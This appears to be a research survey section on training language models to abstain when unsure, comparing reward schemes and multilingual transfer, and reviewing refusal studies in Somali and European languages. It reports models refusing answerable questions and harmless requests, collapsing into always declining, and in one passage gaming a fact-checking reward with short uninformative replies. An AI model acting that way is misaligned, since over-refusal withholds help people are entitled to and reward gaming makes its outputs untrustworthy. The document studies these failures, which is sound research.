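If a model is rewarded only for right answers, guessing always gives it a better chance of reward than abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues argue about tests. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, its share of right answers rose from 39% to 56%, but it stopped declining to answer altogether. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for abstention, similarly found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers made a model worse at abstaining.

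The usual remedy is a three-way reward. TruthRL, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2025, gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. Answering then has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the reward for declining is *r* instead of 0, the break-even probability is (1 + *r*)/2.

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied *r* for two small models on multiple-choice medical questions. The table gives the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers.

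| Reward for declining | Break-even point | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

Jha and colleagues conclude that moderate rewards reduce wrong answers without severe loss of accuracy. But at a reward of 0.3, Qwen3 4B gave 17 fewer right answers per 100 questions than before training, as well as 17 fewer wrong ones. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

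Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model already tries. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never declined to answer before training, and it never declined after training with a reward of −0.25 for declining. Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning taught it to say "I don't know", but it then declined too often. With fine-tuning examples labelled as in R-Tuning and a reward of 0 for declining, it declined to answer 96% of the problems.

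### Checking answers against documents

A three-way reward suits questions with one short answer. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward that also works for long answers. A program retrieves web pages on the topic, and a second model checks whether they contradict the response. The reward is 0 if the second model finds any contradictions and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" gets the same reward as a correct answer. To stop the model from always abstaining, training also penalises it for drifting from its original behaviour. When this penalty was too weak, the model got its rewards by giving very short, uninformative replies.

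For long answers, Chen and colleagues measured hallucination as the share of claims that retrieved documents did not support. Training lowered this share from 61.9% to 37.5% for Qwen3-8B, a relative reduction of 39.3%. In biographies, the model mostly dropped false claims, since the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6 while the number of correct ones barely changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

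The model also learned to decline short questions. On PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects, wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of questions asked, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, the model was as accurate as before, so it had not forgotten the facts.

The method may work less well in languages with few web pages. A false answer earns the full reward if no retrieved page contradicts it. Chen and colleagues also discarded prompts for which they found fewer than three pages, a rule that in Yoruba might remove many of the questions the model most needs training on.

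### Collapse into constant abstention

Granite's 100% abstention rate is an example of a more general failure. Suppose a model is asked a Bengali question eight times, and answers wrongly six times (a reward of −1 each) and declines twice (0 each). The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention +1.73, so training pushes the model strongly towards declining. A harsher penalty would not change these advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size when a group contains only two different rewards.

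A right answer in the group reduces how strongly training favors abstaining. If one of the six wrong answers had been right, it would have had an advantage of +2.12, and each abstention only +0.71. But if each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the probability that all eight are wrong is 0.95⁸, or 0.66. If each has a 50% chance, it is only 0.004.

Gao and colleagues found that, early in training, the most common groups of attempts affecting how often a model declines were those with wrong answers and abstentions but no correct answers. In one of their runs with the three-way reward, Llama 3.1 8B soon declined every question. It could not recover because when all eight attempts are abstentions, they receive equal rewards and the model has nothing to learn from.

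The penalty for drifting from the original model might seem to prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. If *P* is the probability that the model answers, they prove that both the push from the reward and the pull back towards the original model are proportional to

*P* × (1 − *P*)

This is 0.25 when *P* is 50%, but about 0.001 when *P* is 0.1%. Both forces weaken as the model gets close to always abstaining, so it can stay stuck there for a long time.

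In their analysis, collapse happens only if answering every question scores worse on average than declining every question, and if the same weights influence the decision to answer on all questions. Jha and colleagues' results fit the first condition. Granite was right on 47% of the medical questions when it had to answer, and it declined most of them only when the break-even point was above 47%. Qwen3 4B was right on 67.5%, above every break-even point in the table, and never declined more than 41%.

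Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of questions that it usually got right and questions that it usually got wrong. They tracked 500 other questions that it could answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 100% to below 1%, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When they removed the rewards from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median stayed at 100%, so the rewards on the hard questions had caused the model to abstain on questions it could answer. The probability fell just as fast in a 7-billion-parameter version and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

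This failure is probably more common in under-resourced languages, though none of these experiments tested that. A model that is right less often in Bengali than in English will produce more groups without a right answer in Bengali. Training on a mixture of languages could then teach it to decline Bengali questions that it can answer, and perhaps English ones too.

A model with low initial accuracy can still avoid collapse, however. Gao and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with their own method, KARL, on questions it initially got right only about 10% of the time. It still answered 43% of the test questions correctly and declined 39%, much as it did after training on ordinary questions. Training on questions it got right about 90% of the time led to the opposite failure, in which the model declined only 0.5% of the test questions because it had seen too few that it could not answer.

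### Proposed repairs

KARL bases each attempt's reward on the results of its whole group. If at least one attempt is right, right answers earn +1, while wrong answers and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. This alone does not remove the bias, because in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, each wrong answer still gets an advantage of −0.58 and each abstention gets +1.73.

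The first stage of training eases this problem by using a plain reward for half of the questions, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. When a group has no right answer to one of those questions, its rewards are all equal and don't favor any response over another. The second stage uses the group-dependent reward for all questions. The table compares the results on Natural Questions, as percentages of questions asked.

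| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen2.5 7B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 / 55 / 6 | 23 / 45 / 33 |
| R-Tuning | 25 / 18 / 57 | 9 / 3 / 87 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56 / 44 / 0 | 37 / 63 / 0 |
| Three-way reward | 35 / 12 / 54 | 12 / 5 / 83 |
| KARL | 43 / 17 / 41 | 26 / 24 / 50 |

KARL is the only method here that reduced wrong answers in both models without reducing right ones. Llama's wrong answers fell by 38.6 percentage points and its right answers rose by 4.0. On the multiple-choice science questions where R-Tuning had failed, Llama still got 80% right after training with KARL.

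Gao and colleagues rank KARL first by a reliability score that rewards a balance between answering and declining. If wrong answers instead carry a fixed penalty, the ranking depends on its size. When a right answer earns 1 point, KARL beats the three-way reward for Llama only if a wrong answer loses less than 1.5 points, and for Qwen only if it loses less than about 0.75. An operator giving medical advice might prefer the more cautious models.

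The method also depends on its settings. When the first stage used only the plain reward, Llama stopped abstaining, and the second stage could not restore the behavior because there were no abstentions left to reward. With four attempts per question instead of eight, its correct answers fell to 32%. Four attempts often miss an answer the model can give. If each attempt has a 30% chance of being right, all four fail 24% of the time, compared with 6% for eight.

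Pan and colleagues keep the three-way reward in their method, TIAR, but adjust the advantage of each abstention afterwards by adding

1 − 2 × (right answers ÷ answers given)

When five of eight attempts are right, one is wrong and two are abstentions, this lowers the advantage of abstaining from −0.71 to −1.37, which discourages unnecessary abstention on questions the model usually gets right. But in the group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, it raises the advantage from +1.73 to +2.73, which strengthens the incentive to abstain that causes collapse.

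The measured benefit of TIAR is small. For Llama 3.1 8B, it had a higher abstention F1 than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 datasets, and higher accuracy on only 11 of 24. Abstention F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. These results are close to what chance would give, and Pan and colleagues trained each model only once.

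Che and colleagues propose removing the option to decline during training. The model always answers and also reports a confidence *c* between 0 and 1. If *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its reward is

2 × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it would also reward a model for becoming less accurate. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence earns 0.79 on average from this term, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% earns 1. The extra 2 points for a right answer outweigh this difference. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%.

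An operator then withholds answers below a chosen confidence, as with methods that leave the model unchanged. This avoids the collapse but brings back the problem Du and colleagues measured: a threshold chosen in English lets through too many errors in Tamil or Swahili.

### Labels for each language

Gao and colleagues point out that developers have to make new labels for each model, because whether a question is "known" depends on the model. By the same reasoning, developers have to make new labels for each language. Llama 3.3 answers the Irion County question correctly in English, so an English test labels it as known. If a developer translates that example into Bengali with the answer "Mertzon", the training set gains a fact that the model cannot produce in Bengali. Gekhman and colleagues found that facts of this kind encourage guessing. A Bengali test would label the question unknown,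 and the model would learn to decline it.

Copying labels from one language to another can also teach false abstention. Gemini 2.5 Flash reliably gave the founding year of Kreeda Bharti in Hindi but often failed to give it in Hebrew. If an "I don't know" label based on its Hebrew answers were copied into Hindi, the model would learn to decline a question it can answer in Hindi.

Such mismatches are common. Even Gemini 3.5 Flash answered 18% of Romanou and colleagues' regional questions correctly in only one of the two languages, though some of these cases were due to luck. Many labels copied from English could therefore be wrong.

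Making labels in each language takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues ran their model more than 15 million times to label one English dataset. Marking is also less reliable outside English, where Datta and colleagues' automatic rule rejected some correct answers because of their spelling. Each such mistake could produce an "I don't know" label for something the model knows. Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels prepared in advance, but it still requires marking every attempt.

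Zhang and colleagues tested a way to sort questions without an answer key. They had the model answer each question ten times and treated the half with the most varied answers as uncertain. This worked about as well as checking the answers, and often better. The method would be attractive in a language with few reliable answer keys, but it would label a misconception as certain if the model repeated it every time.

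None of the studies in this section that trained models to abstain reports results outside English. Chen and colleagues took their training prompts from WildChat, a multilingual collection of user conversations, but their benchmarks are in English. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), which trains models to abstain on questions about time, lists its restriction to English as a limitation. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) trained models in 12 languages, but to refuse harmful requests rather than to abstain from questions they can't answer.

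## Whether abstention training works in under-resourced languages

A direct test would be to train a model to abstain in some languages, such as English and Hindi, and then question it in others, such as Bengali and Yoruba. In each language, researchers would compare the trained model with the untrained one. They would count each model's wrong answers, its total answers, and the questions it declined but could have answered correctly.

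No known study has this full design. Most work on abstention in several languages does not change the model's weights. As Sun and colleagues note, it relies on models writing feedback and reviewing their own answers. Feng and colleagues' instruction-tuned baseline did badly in low-resource languages, but their paper does not describe the baseline's training in enough detail to settle the question. The other evidence comes from studies that use only part of the design, or that train models to refuse harmful requests instead.

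### Questions that a text does not answer

Work presented in 2025 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, trains models on English and tests them on unanswerable questions in other languages, using the miXQuAD and MLQA-IDK datasets. This is the right combination of languages for testing whether abstention training transfers from English. But the answers to these questions are missing from a supplied text, not from the model's memory.

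If a Bengali text describes Irion County without naming its county seat, a model asked for the seat and told to rely on the text should decline to answer, even if it remembers that the seat is Mertzon. It only has to compare the question with the text, not judge what it can recall. Translating an English training example also doesn't change whether the text contains the answer, so the example keeps its correct label. Good results on this task would show that a habit of declining can carry over to Bengali, but not that the model can tell which facts it can't recall in Bengali.

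*Knowing When You Don't Know* (2023) covers a similar task in 18 languages. Its dataset, NoMIRACL, includes questions for which human annotators judged every retrieved passage irrelevant. Models often invented answers to these questions, and they also failed to recognise relevant passages for others. The paper says that fine-tuning models on part of the dataset "can be tricky".

*IDK-MRC* (2022) is a set of Indonesian reading questions, some of which are unanswerable. Models trained on it beat all the baselines on its test questions, while models trained on TyDiQA, an older question set, scored extremely low on the unanswerable ones. Models evidently need examples of abstention to learn to abstain, though the test questions came from the same dataset as the training examples and covered only one language.

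### Invented people and places in Southeast Asian languages

*SeaLLMs 3* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained to abstain when they can't answer from memory. The team, at the Chinese company Alibaba, trained Qwen2 further to strengthen its Southeast Asian languages, then fine-tuned it on instructions in a fairly balanced mix of languages. Some examples taught the model to decline questions beyond its knowledge, such as questions about people or things that don't exist. The team doesn't say how many such examples it used or in which languages.

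The developers tested refusals in five languages with SeaRefuse, which mixes answerable questions with questions about invented people and things. It has two versions. GPT-4o wrote the unanswerable questions for one, and linguists revised machine-written questions for the other. The table gives F1 scores for correctly refusing the unanswerable questions. The Llama 3, Qwen2 and SeaLLMs 3 models are chat versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

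| Test and model | English | Chinese | Vietnamese | Thai | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised by linguists: Llama 3 | 80.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| Revised by linguists: Qwen2 | 66.7 | 42.8 | 62.8 | 60.5 | 63.5 |
| Revised by linguists: SeaLLMs 3 | 80.4 | 81.8 | 83.8 | 84.6 | 89.7 |
| Written by GPT-4o: Llama 3 | 72.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| Written by GPT-4o: Qwen2 | 63.7 | 35.8 | 52.9 | 46.4 | 55.9 |
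| Written by GPT-4o: SeaLLMs 3 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 78.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 |

SeaLLMs 3 beat Qwen2 in every language on both versions. On the questions that linguists revised, its lead ranged from 13.7 points in English to 39.0 in Chinese. This is the most encouraging result for abstention training outside English, but the scores hide how often the model refused questions it could have answered. If *R* is the number of unanswerable questions refused, *M* the number answered, and *F* the number of answerable questions refused,

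F1 = 2*R* ÷ (2*R* + *M* + *F*)

If half of the questions are answerable, as in Xiao and colleagues' probe experiments, a model that refused every question would score 66.7. SeaLLMs 3 scored lower than that in Thai on the GPT-4o questions. On the other version, it scored 84.6 in Thai, which it could have reached while refusing anywhere from none to 36% of the answerable questions.

Llama 3's zeros are also ambiguous. The developers detected refusals by searching replies for key phrases, with a separate list for each language. If Llama 3 declined Thai questions in English, a search for Thai phrases would have missed those refusals. Its tendency to decline may therefore not have transferred between languages, or the model may have declined in the wrong language.

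The comparison with Qwen2 can't isolate the effect of the refusal examples either, because SeaLLMs 3 also had different language training and different instructions. The developers didn't publish results for a version trained without those examples. Some of SeaLLMs 3's success may also come from recognising invented names, as with Xiao and colleagues' probes.

SeaLLMs 3 also covers Tagalog, Malay, Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Javanese, but the team didn't test in any of these languages whether the model refuses questions about invented things. SeaLLMs' *Large Language Models for Southeast Asia* lists the team's later models, including Babel, which covers the 25 most spoken languages, and an audio model. Neither has any known scores on questions about invented people or things.

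### Adapting a model to French or Greek

Training in a language can change how often a model declines in it, even if the training isn't meant to teach abstention. The evidence comes from *More Capable, Less Faithful*, the August 2026 study of unsolvable mathematics, which tested two versions of Llama 3.1 8B that other developers had adapted, one to French and one to Greek. The test has 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, which omit or contradict essential information. Claude Sonnet 5 translated them from English, and people checked the translations.

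When the prompt allowed abstention, each adapted model abstained most in the language it was adapted to, on both solvable and unsolvable problems. The researchers conclude that adaptation made the models more likely to abstain in that language regardless of the problem.

Better mathematical ability can't explain the change. With an ordinary prompt, the French-adapted model solved 7.4% of the solvable problems in French, compared with 15.0% for the original Llama. The Greek-adapted model solved 14.7% in Greek, about the same as the original's 14.4%. A probe of the Greek-adapted model was also worse in Greek than in English at detecting whether a problem was solvable, with an AUROC 0.079 lower. This was the largest gap between the two languages among the six models, despite the adaptation.

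On the unsolvable problems, the researchers also measured how often a model's written verdict matched the probe's prediction. When the prompt allowed abstention, the two matched in 55.6% of Greek cases for the Greek-adapted model and 52.3% for the original Llama, so adaptation did little to align the model's answers with its internal signal.

Unsolvable problems don't test for missing knowledge, but the result shows a weakness in simple before-and-after tests. If a developer trains a model on Bengali examples of abstention and the model then declines more often in Bengali, the increase might come from the Bengali text alone. Researchers would need to compare the model with one trained on as many Bengali examples without abstentions.

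### Refusing harmful requests in Somali

Far more studies have tested whether models refuse harmful requests in several languages than whether they abstain when they don't know the answer. Developers usually train and test refusal in English first, so these studies give some idea of how far training a model to decline carries over to other languages.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open models 100 harmful requests in English and in Somali, which has 15 to 20 million native speakers. A Claude model classified each reply as a refusal, compliance or unclear (off-topic, incoherent or in an unrelated language). Dahir, a native speaker, labelled the 34 replies that Claude declined to classify. The last two columns come from a separate set of 50 harmless Somali requests, and Dahir judged every reply to these.

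| Model | Refused in English | Refused in Somali | Complied in Somali | Unclear in Somali | Harmless: helpful reply | Harmless: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya 23 8B | 83% | 5% | 4% | 91% | 2% | 34% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 60% | 10% | 30% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 7% | 12% | 81% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 25% | 4% | 71% | 0% | 12% |

All four models refused far less often in Somali, but they seldom gave harmful help instead. Of the 30 Somali replies counted as compliance, only nine were coherent passages mainly in Somali, and Gemma wrote all nine. Gemma and Qwen refused in 86% of their replies that were clear enough to classify. Llama and Qwen almost never gave a helpful reply even to harmless requests, so they refused less often partly because they failed to write usable Somali.

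Aya refused 34% of the harmless requests and only 5% of the harmful ones. The two sets contain different requests and had different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Aya's Somali refusals had little to do with whether a request was harmful. Abstention could have the same problem if a model said "I don't know" in Somali about as often when it knew the answer as when it didn't.

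All four models also received an English instruction to be "helpful, harmless, and honest", which may have influenced them less when the request was in Somali. Larger and newer models may write Somali well enough to avoid most of these failures.

### Refusal training in European languages

Dahir tested existing models, whereas *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* compared different training languages. The researchers started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B that complied with most harmful requests, then trained these models on pairs of responses in which the preferred response was always a refusal. They used 2,889 pairs in each of 12 European languages. The table gives the share of harmful test requests that still produced a harmful answer. The six lower-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

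| Languages of the training examples | 8B: higher-resource | 8B: lower-resource | 70B: higher-resource | 70B: lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six higher-resource languages | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

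Refusal training in English largely carried over to the other languages, removing 87% of the 70B model's harmful answers in the lower-resource languages. But some large gaps remained. In Slovenian, for example, the harmful-answer rate was 19.8%, compared with 1.5% after training in all twelve languages. Part of that difference may be because the twelve-language training used twelve times as many examples.

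The researchers also trained the 8B model on each language separately. In four of the six lower-resource languages, English examples left fewer harmful answers than examples in the language itself. In Latvian, for instance, the rate was 6.2% after training in English and 8.1% after training in Latvian. Training in Lithuanian, the closest relative of Latvian among the twelve languages, left a higher rate of 13.8% in Latvian. However, the researchers report effective transfer between some related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

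As a side effect, English examples reduced the share of the smaller model's replies written in the language of the request by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. A Slovak speaker may not understand an "I don't know" in English, whereas a refusal in English still withholds harmful help.

The result also depends on the model and the test. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) took models whose refusal training used only high-resource languages and tested them on harmful requests in a wider range of languages. Gemma 2 9B gave harmful answers to 1.16% of the requests in the AdvBench-x set. Qwen3 8B gave harmful answers to 5.88% of the requests in AdvBench-x and 23.39% of those in another set, MultiJail.

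Abstention will probably transfer less well than these refusals did. A request for help with a bank robbery is harmful in every language, so a model can apply in Latvian what it learned in English, but the factual questions it should decline differ between languages. Meta had also trained the original Llama models to refuse, so the new examples may have restored that behavior rather than taught it. Finally, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so a test of abstention would need to include questions that the model can answer.

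*How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) includes a safety version of that check. It measured how often models refused harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, before and after safety training in many languages, and it left 16 other languages out of the training. Llama's rate of mistaken refusals fell from 22.0% to 4.9% in Basque and from 17.8% to zero in Bosnian, both of which were left out. In English it barely changed, from 6.4% to 5.8%. The benefits of training can therefore extend to languages missing from the training examples, at least for this kind of mistake. A study of abstention could use the same design, replacing the harmless and harmful requests with questions that the model can and cannot answer.

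### English, translated or local examples

A developer who wants a model to abstain in Bengali could train it on English examples, translate those examples, or write new ones in Bengali. English examples are the cheapest, and the refusal experiments suggest that they would make the model more likely to decline questions in other languages, but they are less likely to teach it which Bengali questions to decline. Datta and colleagues' detectors of wrong answers performed close to chance in Bengali when trained only on English, and recovered most of their performance when trained on all five languages. Abstention training changes the model itself, so it may not fail in the same way, but the model still has to learn to distinguish the answers it gets right in Bengali from those it gets wrong.

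*CCL-XCoT*, a 2025 study of hallucination across languages, also found that ordinary fine-tuning on specialised English data did not carry over well to answers in other languages. It reports that 85% of English answers were free of hallucinations, compared with 24% in low-resource languages, and that larger models and more training data didn't close the gap. Its method reduces hallucination by transferring knowledge from English, not by abstention.

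Translation gives a developer many Bengali examples quickly, but ordinary factual questions then need new labels based on the model's answers in Bengali. Translation also introduces errors. *IDK-MRC* checked a sample of 100 questions from an Indonesian translation of SQuAD 2.0, an English reading test, and found that 43 had a translation error or a wrong or incomplete answer. Translation programs have improved since 2022, but a language with little training text probably has worse ones than Indonesian does. Pairing a garbled question with its original answer teaches the model to answer something it can't understand. If retesting labels the garbled question "I don't know", the model may learn to decline when the Bengali is bad rather than when it lacks the fact.

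Examples written in Bengali avoid these errors and can cover subjects that English question sets leave out, such as local food and customs. They cost more, because fluent speakers have to write the questions and check the answers. The Latvian result suggests that examples written in the target language are not always better, but the researchers generated theirs with models, which probably made them worse than examples written by people.

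On this evidence, a sensible first attempt would combine English examples with translated ones in as many languages as possible. The developer would relabel each question according to the model's own answers in that language and have fluent speakers check a sample. The developer would then spend any money for new questions on local subjects first. This suggestion is a judgement based on related tasks. Training on more languages could also make a small model worse, as it did for the 8B model in the lower-resource European languages.

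### How to run the decisive test

Researchers could compare these choices by training several copies of one open model on the same number of questions. Each copy would differ from another in one main respect:

| Training | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| None | How often the model is wrong and declines at the start |
| Several languages, answers only | The effect of fine-tuning without abstention |
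| English only, with "I don't know" examples | How far abstention transfers from English |
| Several languages, translated, with English labels | Whether translation alone is enough |
| Several languages, translated, with new labels | The benefit of testing the model in each language |
| Several languages, local questions and new labels | The further benefit of local examples |

The researchers should train the answers-only copy only on facts the model already knows, because Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts encourages guessing. The training examples for every copy should exclude the test languages, which might be Bengali, Yoruba and Somali. The researchers could then repeat the training with those languages included to find out how much leaving them out worsens the results.

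The test should use facts the model has to recall, with equivalent questions in every language and a further set on local subjects. The model must also be able to answer some of the questions correctly. If it gets nearly everything wrong in a language, it should decline every question, and the test can't show whether it has learned to tell which questions it can answer.

Fluent speakers should mark a large sample of the replies as right, wrong, declined or unclear. Without the "unclear" category, incoherent Somali text might count as a wrong answer or as an abstention, depending on the marking program. A reply that declines in the wrong language should still count as an abstention, but the researchers should report the language separately.

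A fall in wrong answers can have several causes, so the researchers should compare each reply with the untrained model's reply to the same question. Suppose that the untrained model answers everything, which is nearly what the commercial models did on the medical questions in *HealMed*, and that no reply is unclear. Then

fall in wrong answers = *D* + *G* − *L*

where *D* is the share of questions that went from wrong to declined, *G* the share that went from wrong to right, and *L* the share that went from right to wrong. Only *D* comes from abstention. If *G* accounts for most of the fall, the training has mainly improved recall.

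The researchers should compare *D* with *F*, the share of questions that went from right to declined. Suppose the untrained model gets 30 of 100 Yoruba questions right and the trained one declines 50. Declining at random would withhold about 35 wrong answers and 15 right ones. If the trained model withholds 43 wrong answers and 7 right ones, it has at least partly learned to decline the Yoruba questions it would get wrong.

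Abstention training would still have to remove more wrong answers than a simpler method, in which the researchers set a cut-off on the untrained model's confidence so that it also declines 50 questions. If the cut-off removes as many wrong answers, the only benefit of training is that the model abstains without outside help. The researchers should also ask the declined questions in English, to count how many could have been answered through translation.

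Small samples would make the false-abstention rate, the most important figure, unreliable, because false abstentions can occur only on questions the model would have answered correctly. If the model would answer 30% of questions correctly, a 100-question test includes about 30 such questions, and a measured false-abstention rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 14 points. With 1,000 questions in each language, the margin falls to about 4.5 points.
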